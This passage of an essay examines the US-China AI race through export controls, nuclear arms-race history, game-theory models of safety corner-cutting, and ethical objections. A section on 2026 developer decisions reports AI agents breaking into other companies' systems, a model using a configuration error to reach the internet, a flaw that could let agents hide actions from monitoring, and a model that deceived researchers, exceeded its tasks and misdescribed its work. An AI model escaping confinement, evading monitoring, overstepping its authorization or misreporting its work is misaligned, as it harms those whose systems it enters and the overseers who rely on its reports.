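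In September 2022, Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also applied to some goods that foreign companies made with American technology. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, writes in The Cairo Review that they forced Japan and the Netherlands into the contest.

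Fear of a race for AGI did not necessarily cause the controls. Officials mostly justified them by saying that China's army could use the chips, for instance in supercomputers that model weapons, and ChatGPT didn't exist yet. Sullivan clearly believed in a technological race, but a government could have adopted many of the same rules just to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons.

Triolo thinks the belief in a race for AGI has since become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". He points to Huawei, which is trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. He also sees China's bans on exporting critical minerals and rare earths as retaliation for the controls. But China announced the April 2025 restrictions on rare earths days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, so the trade war probably explains them better.

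Foreign pressure can also make it easier for Chinese leaders to respond. According to *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023), the government asked the public in 2018 how it should react to Trump's tariff threats. It later justified its own tariffs by saying that public opinion was on its side.

### How much of China's chip drive came first

China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan from 2015, set targets for replacing foreign components. The government's main investment fund for chips, which has raised money in three rounds, is even older.

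| Round | Year | Amount | American restrictions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 billion yuan | No broad controls on AI chips |
| Second | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Bans on sales to ZTE (2018, later lifted) and Huawei (2019) |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | The October 2022 rules and the tighter rules of 2023 |

The first two rounds together raised almost exactly as much as the third, so by this measure about half of the money came before the October 2022 rules, and only about a fifth came before the United States began to cut off large Chinese companies. The second round was 47 percent larger than the first, and the same growth would have produced a third round of about 300 billion yuan even without the controls. But two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the fund's totals exclude tax breaks and local subsidies.

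Chinese engineers had also made progress before the controls. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was producing some 7-nanometre chips by the summer of 2022, which surprised many people in Washington.

The export controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than the goals of the government. Before 2022, a company like Alibaba had little reason to buy a Chinese AI chip, since Nvidia's were better and easy to get. Once it couldn't be sure of buying from Nvidia, it had a good reason to help Huawei improve its chips. So the controls seem to have strengthened an effort that already existed, though nobody can say by how much, because we can't observe what would have happened without them.

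In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It reversed that decision in the summer, and in December it approved exports of the much more powerful H200. Rendall and colleagues see this repeated loosening as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently been racing either.

When China could buy good American chips again, it limited H200 imports to protect its own chipmakers. One might not expect this if American pressure were the main cause of China's chip drive. Perhaps the government wanted independence all along and would have pursued it anyway. Or perhaps Chinese leaders learned from the export controls that the United States could cut them off at any time, and a later change of policy couldn't reassure them. The second explanation is more worrying, because it would mean that a race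 could start from a mistaken belief and continue after everyone had corrected it.

### Two nuclear sprints

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe two past cases in which the United States misjudged its rivals' weapons.

In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. They feared that it could use this "missile gap" to blackmail the world or destroy American forces in a surprise attack. As late as June 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 missile launchers ready for use. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, later gave the real number of Soviet missiles as four, all at one site, while the United States had about 40.

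Belfield and Ruhl say the army and navy had doubted the missile gap, but others sidelined their objections. The true figures then stayed secret for years. Belfield and Ruhl think the American sprint hastened today's situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

The missile gap also fits the view of Sir Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy at King's College London, who contributed to the anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026). According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's introduction to the book, also titled *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), Freedman shows how domestic pressures can trap states in a competition as much as real geopolitical needs do. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the air force wanted more missiles. The Soviet Union had only four missiles, but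 neither Kennedy nor the air force had much to gain from finding that out.

The other example is the Manhattan Project. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort, because his advisers expected it to take three or four years. The American project went on to use 0.4 percent of the country's output in 1944. Belfield and Ruhl think that the scientists were right to support it in 1942, given how little they knew, but that better intelligence might have made it less necessary.

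The atomic bomb is probably the clearest case of a mistaken belief about one rival leading to a race with another. The United States believed it was racing Germany to build the bomb. Germany was not making an all-out effort, but the American bomb led Stalin to make one.

The missile gap is a less clear example. The Soviet Union built a huge missile force in the 1960s and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970, which could mean that the false alarm had come true. But by then the United States had stopped adding to its own missiles, and the Soviet Union kept building.

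### Whether rivals really react to each other

Defenders of a larger American nuclear force argue that countries arm themselves mostly for reasons of their own. Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023) make this case in *A Misleading Metaphor*, citing a classified study that Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe completed for RAND in 1973. The study found that American and Soviet reactions to each other were slow, occasional and too varied for any general theory to explain. A Pentagon history completed in 1981 reached similar conclusions. Interviews after the Cold War suggested that the Soviet build-up came largely from a powerful arms bureaucracy that wanted to keep its factories busy.

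In Richardson's terms, they are saying r is small and b is large, so a false alarm in Washington would have little effect on Moscow or Beijing. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) also cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who concluded in the 1970s that the United States had not started the arms race with the Soviet Union.

Costlow and colleagues' best modern example is China, which kept a small nuclear arsenal for more than half a century while the superpowers built tens of thousands of weapons. China is now expanding its arsenal quickly, even though the American stockpile has shrunk by more than 80 percent since the fall of the Berlin Wall. They attribute the expansion to Xi Jinping. They also quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said of the Soviet Union, "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build."

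But China could be reacting to American missile defences as well as warheads. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that had limited missile defences, and then built interceptors in Alaska and California. A country with a few dozen missiles that can reach the United States has more to fear from interceptors than one with a thousand. The three writers also want a larger American arsenal, which would be harder to argue for if rivals reacted strongly to it. Still, the Cold War studies are good evidence against any simple story in which each side copies the other.

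The same reasoning creates a problem for both sides of the AI debate. If China builds chips and models mainly for its own reasons, American talk of a race has done less damage than critics think. But then American haste isn't a defence against a Chinese reaction, and anyone who wants to race has to show that China's own plans are dangerous. The National Institute for Public Policy tries to do this in a July 2026 article that traces the contest over technology to opposed American and Chinese aims for the world order. If that is right, the rivalry would continue even if everyone stopped calling it a race.

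Rivals also seem to react more to each other's capabilities than to each other's statements. No American speech prompted Stalin to expand his atomic project. In 2016 and 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated two of the world's best players of Go, a game that began in China. Kai-Fu Lee called this China's "Sputnik moment", and the State Council published its AI plan two months after the second match. By contrast, years of American speeches about a race to AGI have not led the Chinese government to start a Manhattan Project of its own. Rendall and colleagues warn that China "may feel compelled" to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted, but this is a forecast, and the idea became widely accepted in Washington some time ago.

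However, words can affect capabilities. American officials who believe they are in an AI arms race have asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars for AI and drones, and Chinese generals can see those requests. Words can also change what a capability seems to be for. A giant data centre looks less threatening if its owner says it is for designing drugs than if the government says it is for global dominance. The evidence is mostly against the idea that talk provokes rivals directly, but talk may still provoke them by changing policy, which is what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's successors worry about most.

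### When the fear is justified

Some feared rivals really are racing. Germany was rearming in the 1930s, as Winston Churchill warned, and Britain would have been safer if it had believed him sooner. A government that dismissed every such warning as a self-fulfilling prophecy would eventually make a terrible mistake.

Belfield and Ruhl agree that some sprints are justified. They advise gathering as much intelligence as possible about a rival's abilities and intentions, and assessing it without being swayed by alarmists. This is sensible, and satellite photographs helped dispel fears of a missile gap, but they can't show how good an AI model is.

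A rival may also want to look stronger than it is, and its false claims can start a race in which it has the most to lose. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who points out that AI advances are fairly easy to fake and that a convincing fake could lead other countries to spend heavily on copying something impossible. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged belief in the missile gap by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

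### Warnings that spread the idea

People who warn against a race also have to talk about one, and some of the ideas behind the American race began with people worried about AI itself. Triolo traces the export controls partly to researchers who wanted to limit access to computing power to keep anyone from misusing advanced AI. He says officials and think tanks later came to apply the idea mainly to China. Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage as a danger years before anyone in Washington treated it as a reason to hurry. Triolo also quotes Dario Amodei, who warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes" but was calling for tighter chip controls by 2025.

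Warnings about an arms race can also work as intended. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the only article that clearly changed opinion was about the danger of an arms race, and it made people less keen on military AI. Costlow and colleagues think talk of an "arms race" has the same effect in nuclear policy, making members of Congress afraid to approve weapons the country needs. The term seems to discourage a build-up when people hear it as a warning about war, and to encourage one when they hear it as a contest their country might lose.

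When Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper in 2017, silence might still have been an option, at least for researchers who thought the idea of an AI race would fade if nobody discussed it. Now that the American president talks about the race in interviews, a critic who avoids the subject protects nobody from the idea. It is more practical for critics to ask what China is actually doing than to repeat that "a race is under way and we must stop it", which concedes that there is one.

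## How competition can reduce safety

If talk of a race does start one, developers may cut corners to win it. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom" on safety practices and the rules that govern them. But most industries are competitive, and most of their products are reasonably safe. Airlines, for example, compete for passengers without skipping repairs. Researchers have therefore used game theory to work out when competition makes developers careless, and by how much.

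### A model of corner-cutting

Many later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described in a technical report and published in a journal in 2016. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
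- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

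μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 1, the weakest team can match the strongest by dropping all its precautions, provided the strongest keeps all of its own. If μ is 10, dropping precautions hardly helps the weakest team.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

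- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own win is worth s on average, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so replacing one with the other gains it se. The total gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work. The loss is ε/n.

No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, and

s = μ/(ne)

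If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. The formula matches the one in the paper.

Suppose two teams start at full safety, with μ and e both equal to 1. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01, and loses only 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where winning is worth only half as much and another cut would gain no more than it lost. The table shows the safety level that teams choose when μ is 1.

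| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0.5 | 1 |
| Five teams | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ten teams | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In this model, two bitter rivals have an even chance of causing a disaster. Each team has a 25 percent chance of ending up with a working AI, compared with 50 percent if both were fully safe. With five teams, each has a 4 percent chance instead of 20 percent. The teams make a disaster likely even though none of them is reckless or stupid and all of them think a disaster is at least as bad as any other outcome.

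Race talk could affect enmity (e), although the model doesn't include speeches. A politician who says that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe implies that American developers' enmity should be close to 1. In the two-team example, halving enmity would remove the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and sharing discoveries to reduce enmity, and encouraging teams to merge so that there are fewer of them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that promise to share very large profits, which should make losing less painful.

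### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other.

When two teams with an enmity of 1 each know their own capability but not their rival's, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4, and a team with 0.2 chooses 0.1. The weak team rarely wins, so it seldom suffers for its carelessness. Strong teams also stop short of full safety, because a careless rival might overtake them.

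If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, for example, a team that leads by 0.3 can maintain a safety level of 0.3. If it were any more careful, a rival that took no precautions could beat it.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No information | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
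|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 4, enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because no team knows that it is weak enough to need a gamble. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on the circumstances. When capability matters a lot, as in the last row, private knowledge is safer. With private knowledge, the winner is careless only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. With public knowledge, the winner is careless whenever the two teams are close in capability.

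Race talk can also do harm by making a leader underestimate its lead, because a leader takes precautions according to the lead it thinks it has. When enmity is at its maximum, an American company that is 0.6 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead will choose a safety level of 0.1 instead of 0.6. An official report that wrongly called the two countries "neck and neck" could therefore make American AI less safe, even if it didn't make anyone more hostile to China.

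### What changes when luck matters

In this first model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research is less predictable, and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model with a number m, which they call decisiveness. The chance that the team with the higher score wins is:

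1 / (1 + exp(−m × difference in scores))

If the difference is 0.2, the better team wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6, and 98 percent when m is 20. When m is low, states gain little by cutting corners, so they are more careful.

Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues give, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge as long as m is below about 6, and more dangerous only when small leads nearly decide the race. This partly supports Sarah Kreps's case for an open race. Openness should help while nobody knows which research will work, but it could become dangerous near the end, when both sides know how much work remains and how far the other has got.

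The early history of the atomic bomb seems to fit. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily to build one quickly. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 although some physicists still worried, despite reassuring calculations, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which would explain the secrecy and spending without any change in m. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of losing to Germany can't explain why the Americans didn't wait.

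Emery-Xu and colleagues use other cases to illustrate the effect of information. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was close behind the Soviet Union in space, and it launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, but no rival raced to match it. The second case is not very convincing, because most of South Africa's neighbours could not have built a bomb even if they had known about the weapons. Four or five examples that the modellers chose themselves can't show that the model is right.

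The model's results are worse if the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. This seems likely with AI, since a company that comes second usually keeps its systems. Each state then depends partly on its rival's precautions, and its own protect it less. Suppose neither state knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both states' precautions matter equally. If the states were already choosing less than full safety, they now choose half as much safety as before.

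### Safer technology and frustrated laggards

A model with a single choice of safety level poorly represents a contest that lasts for years. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose repeatedly. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a risky technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Waiting gives it a chance to learn more, but its rival may deploy first.

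Stafford and colleagues found that safety research can increase the total danger, because a state may start using a technology that it had considered too risky. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, both states use it whenever they can. Between 17 and 20 percent, the trailing state can hold back, and above 20 percent, the leader can too. So a discovery that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 percent could lead both states to use a technology they would otherwise have left alone.

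The percentages depend on numbers that Stafford and colleagues picked for the example. Past a certain point, making the technology safer always reduces the danger. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals were going to use the technology anyway. The model therefore implies that if the United States shared its safety research with China, as has been suggested, this would be less likely to backfire when relations between the two countries are worse.

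Stafford and colleagues also argue that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. A hostile state that is slightly behind may gamble on an unsafe technology because it expects to lose otherwise, just as a football team that is one goal down in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward. If the state catches up, it has a fair chance of winning without gambling. A state that is very far behind, or that would not much mind losing, waits.

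If this is right, American export controls could make a capable and hostile rival less careful by keeping it a year behind instead of letting it draw level. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests the opposite, because in its model a longer lead lets the leader be safer. The two models differ in whether a laggard can wait and learn, and nobody has shown which is closer to the truth for AI. *The IAEA Solution* describes a way to avoid the problem, in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology.

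### When rules help and when they hurt

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when regulation would improve the outcome. In the model, developers compete in pairs and tend to copy those who are doing better. Careless developers work k times as fast as careful ones, but with probability p they suffer a disaster and lose everything they have won.

Suppose the final prize is close and worth far more than any profits along the way. If everyone is careless, prizes arrive k times as often, but developers keep only a fraction 1 − p of them. Developers as a group are therefore better off being careful when k(1 − p) is less than 1, which means:

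p > 1 − 1/k

An individual developer has a different calculation. Suppose half of its rivals are careful and half are careless. A careless developer beats the careful ones and ties with the careless ones, so it gets three-quarters of the prize on average. A careful developer gets only a quarter. Being careful is the better choice for an individual only when 0.75k(1 − p) is less than 0.25, or:

p > 1 − 1/(3k)

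If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

| Chance of disaster from carelessness | Best for developers as a group | What developers do | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Care | Care | None |

In the first row, "harmful" means harmful to developers, because the model measures welfare by their average payoff. An opponent of regulation who used this row to argue that rules only slow down progress unless AI is extremely dangerous would be leaving out everyone else whom a disaster might hurt. If each disaster also did other people harm equal to ten times the value of the prize, the lower threshold would fall from 33 percent to about 3 percent. Many AI researchers think the danger from advanced AI is greater than that, so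 by their estimates the model supports regulation.

Careful developers do better when the end of the race is far away, because steady profits then matter more than winning. Han and colleagues found that developers may even be too cautious in that case. The RAND report similarly found that cooperation is easiest while AGI seems distant. A government that keeps announcing that the race is nearly over could make carelessness more attractive, whether or not that is true.

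### Whether fear of disaster is enough to stop a race

Recent models differ on whether a large enough danger would stop a race without regulation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it would not. A catastrophe would hurt every competitor no matter who caused it, so the danger doesn't affect anyone's decision about whether to move first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that countries could agree to a moratorium out of self-interest if an uncontrolled superintelligence could be much worse for them than defeat by a rival. In its model, governments choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

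As in the RAND model, much seems to depend on whether one side's restraint makes the world safer when the other side keeps going.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides developers' incentive to hurry into three parts: impatience for the benefits, disregard for harm to other people, and the desire to beat a competitor to the prize. Only the last comes from racing. A company with no rivals could still move too fast, because it would collect the profits from a new model while the public bore much of the risk. Ending the race between the United States and China, or between OpenAI and Anthropic, would therefore not necessarily make AI development careful.

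### How law and customers can make safety pay

In most of these models, precautions only slow a developer down, but in many industries they also make money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) asks why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though being first to market is very valuable. It argues that a company loses money if its drug is unsafe, because regulators can keep the drug off the market, injured patients can sue, and doctors can prescribe something else. Together these pressures raise the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept.

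Adding a penalty to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that the winner has to pay L if its AI causes a disaster, on top of the harm that everyone suffers. When nobody knows their capability, the same reasoning as before gives:

s = (μ(1 + L)/n + L) / (e + L)

When L is zero, this is the original formula. With μ and e equal to 1, a penalty worth half the prize raises the safety level from 0.5 to 0.83 for two teams, and from 0.2 to 0.53 for five. A penalty as large as the prize makes two teams completely safe. Penalties can therefore keep competing developers from being careless, if someone can enforce them.

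Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought that these incentives were weaker for AI than for other products:

- Customers can't easily tell how safe an AI system is, and the developer may not know either.
- Many of the people it could harm are not customers. A biased system for deciding who gets bail hurts defendants, not the court that bought it.
- A company can't pay for damage that exceeds what it owns, so it has little reason to worry about the largest disasters.
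- Companies can move to countries with looser rules, and regulators may struggle to understand the technology.

The most serious problem is probably that a company can pay only so much, so L is large for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice but small, compared with the harm, for a system that escapes human control. No court could penalize the United States or China either. The comparison with drugs is therefore fairly reassuring about everyday products but much less so about superintelligence.

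Companies may also gain less from being first than they do in the models. Those that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies have found that these benefits often outweigh the advantage of being first. Askell and colleagues admit that they don't know whether being first matters much in AI, and they present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases.

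Askell and colleagues also doubt that companies care only about profit. Many people who work at AI companies want their products to do good, and they can pressure their managers. They warn that treating companies as purely selfish can become self-fulfilling, as can talk of a race between countries.

### What developers did in 2026

Several AI companies competing closely for customers and investors made public decisions about speed and safety in 2026, so the models can be compared with what developers did.

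In February, Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy closely matches the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows when teams know each other's capabilities.

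In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, another of its models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems. They found previously unknown ways out, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had fixed the flaws and cut off internet access.

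It's hard to say whether this fits the models. OpenAI did slow down, but only after its systems had attacked someone, and one pause lasted only two weeks and the other 11 days. The number of holes its agents found suggests its earlier precautions were poor, as one would expect from a developer in a hurry. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found more. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

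KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google as well as OpenAI. Google's model entered three companies' systems in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. The break-ins could have happened because every competitor cut its precautions to about the same level, or because nobody in the industry had realised how good the new models were at hacking. A company without competitors could also have underestimated its model in this way.

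The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits less well with the claim that competition reduces safety. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and that it was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI held it back, even though a developer in a close race should have been tempted to release it anyway.

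Askell and colleagues' argument about customers explains this better. A business doesn't want an AI that opens files without permission and then misdescribes what it did. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. Shelving the model may have helped both safety and sales.

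It also delayed OpenAI only briefly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the news about GPT-6.1 and two and a half to seven weeks after the planned release, which was to be sometime in October. This was days before Anthropic's shares began trading, though the timing may be a coincidence. Holding back a product doesn't necessarily slow research, since a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. The models of competition in this section are mainly about who builds the most powerful AI first, which may depend more on training than on releases.

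Anthropic's decision on 30 November is the hardest to explain as racing. The company delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident or concern had caused the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using newly trained models to help with research on their successors. Amodei admitted to "costly delays" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so the decision risked disappointing new investors.

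In the simplest models of competition, a company with close rivals wouldn't slow down by itself. Anthropic may have had a longer lead than outsiders realised, or its managers may have cared more about safety than a purely selfish team would. It may also have expected to benefit, because a company that has already slowed down is more convincing when it argues for rules that would slow its competitors. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that asked for mandatory testing of all advanced models. Six weeks is also short compared with the lead over China if Trump is right that China is a year behind, though OpenAI was probably much closer.

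### Why these cases can't show the effect of race talk

None of these decisions shows how much the *idea* of a race reduced safety. If OpenAI hurried to release a model before Anthropic did, ordinary business rivalry would be enough to explain it.

Anthropic's behaviour also changed while its message about rivals stayed much the same. Amodei called for tighter chip controls against China long before 2026, and in the November essay he still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Yet Anthropic loosened its pledge in February and slowed its training in November. A belief it held both times can't by itself explain these opposite decisions. The belief could still have made the company less careful throughout the year, but there is no way to observe how Anthropic would have acted without it.

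The effect of competition is hard to isolate because other events between February and November could also have made companies more or less careful. Models from four companies broke into outside systems, politicians and the press turned their attention to AI safety, and Anthropic sold shares to the public. The public also knows only about the decisions that companies announced or journalists uncovered, and a company is more likely to announce a delay for safety than a cut in testing.

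Several safety researchers left leading AI companies in 2024, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, and complained that release dates were taking priority over safety. Their complaint was about commercial deadlines rather than competition with China. Their accounts are more direct evidence of corner-cutting than anything the companies did in public, although people who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff.

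Researchers could learn more about whether competition reduces safety from records of how long each company tested its models before release. Shorter testing when a competitor was about to release something would support the idea. To find out whether race talk matters too, researchers would have to compare periods when competitors were equally close but politicians differed in how often they talked about China. Companies could publish their testing times now, but few have a reason to unless their rivals do too.

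## Ethical objections and the alternatives on offer

Racing could be wrong even for a country that would gain from it, because it could harm others, just as a factory owner may profit from dumping waste that harms people downstream. Critics of the AI race raise this objection on behalf of people who are left out when the race is treated as a game between two governments. Several of these critics, including a former Japanese foreign minister and two envoys for the Paris AI summit, contributed to the Cambridge anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*.

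### Risks imposed on people who have no say

Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that company heads could be risking human extinction. In ordinary Russian roulette, the players at least point the gun at themselves. Written out, the objection is:

1. Racing to build very powerful AI raises the chance of a catastrophe that would harm people everywhere.
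2. Most of these people never agreed to this, and they can't vote out the politicians or dismiss the executives responsible.
3. It is wrong to expose people to a grave risk without their agreement.
4. Racing is therefore wrong.

The third premise is too strong. A city that lets cars on its streets exposes visitors to a risk of death without asking them. Most people accept this because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and drivers have to follow rules and carry insurance. A more plausible premise is that a grave risk needs a justification the people exposed to it could reasonably accept. An AI race still does badly by that standard, since the risk may be large and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

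Nobody knows how large the risk is. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of disaster at 10 to 20 percent, but he said anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess". His estimate covers AI in general, while the objection concerns only the risk that racing adds.

If racing raised the chance of human extinction by even one percentage point, that would mean 82 million expected deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people. About 3.4 million of those deaths would be in the United States and the other 96 percent elsewhere.

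Defenders of racing can reply that restraint imposes risks too. Neither Americans nor the Taiwanese have agreed to live under Chinese domination. If holding back makes that more likely, the American government can only choose which risk to impose. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks lack of consent settles the matter. But it works better for Americans and their allies than for, say, Kenyans, who would suffer from a loss of control over AI whichever superpower won and might not care much which one did. To justify the risk to them, defenders would have to show that an American victory would be better for Kenyans too.

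An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that governments may race even when catastrophe is likely, because they think defeat and the loss of sovereignty would be worse. That belief may well explain why governments race, but it doesn't give bystanders a reason to accept the race.

### Losing the freedoms a race is meant to protect

Many defenders of racing want to win to protect free societies from dictatorship. Their critics reply that a country could win and lose its freedom anyway. The argument assumes that a government in a hurry will weaken the checks that protect its citizens, and that winning is worth little to citizens who lose their freedom.

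Some security hawks share this worry. Maginnis (2026), who has studied threats to the United States for half a century, from Soviet tanks to the Chinese army, describes AI in *We could win the AI war* as a danger "we are building ourselves". According to Computer Weekly, Roy Austin of Howard University's law school argues in the anthology that the arms race view risks a race to the bottom that erodes civil rights and entrenches inequality. He wants excluded communities to help design and run AI systems. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, think the AI giants profit from the race whichever side is ahead. They recommend antitrust enforcement, human rights protections and public alternatives to corporate AI.

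The first premise is more convincing for some policies than for others. Giving the police untested facial recognition, or stopping states from regulating biased hiring software, could take away important freedoms, while building a power station faster takes away very few. So the objection applies to particular measures, not to every attempt to get ahead.

Democracies have also restricted freedoms in emergencies and then restored them. Britain put off the general election due in 1940 until 1945, when voters voted Winston Churchill out of office. Most people would say the delay was far better than a German occupation.

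The comparison with wartime Britain assumes that the emergency will end. Verity Harding, who leads the Cambridge project behind the anthology, argues that AI has no "finish line" after which one country has won. If she is right, a government that suspends protections until victory may never bring them back. Expiry dates would help, but only if they come fairly soon. The ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025, would have lasted twice as long as Britain's wartime delay.

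### Countries outside the contest

Critics object that describing AI development as a race between the United States and China reduces every other country to a market, a supplier or a spectator. They argue that the two rivals shouldn't treat other countries as tools or obstacles, because those countries have interests of their own.

A recent American rule illustrates the complaint. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the company is based in the United States. A Brazilian company that wants advanced chips for its own hospitals may have to wait for permission because of a dispute between the United States and China.

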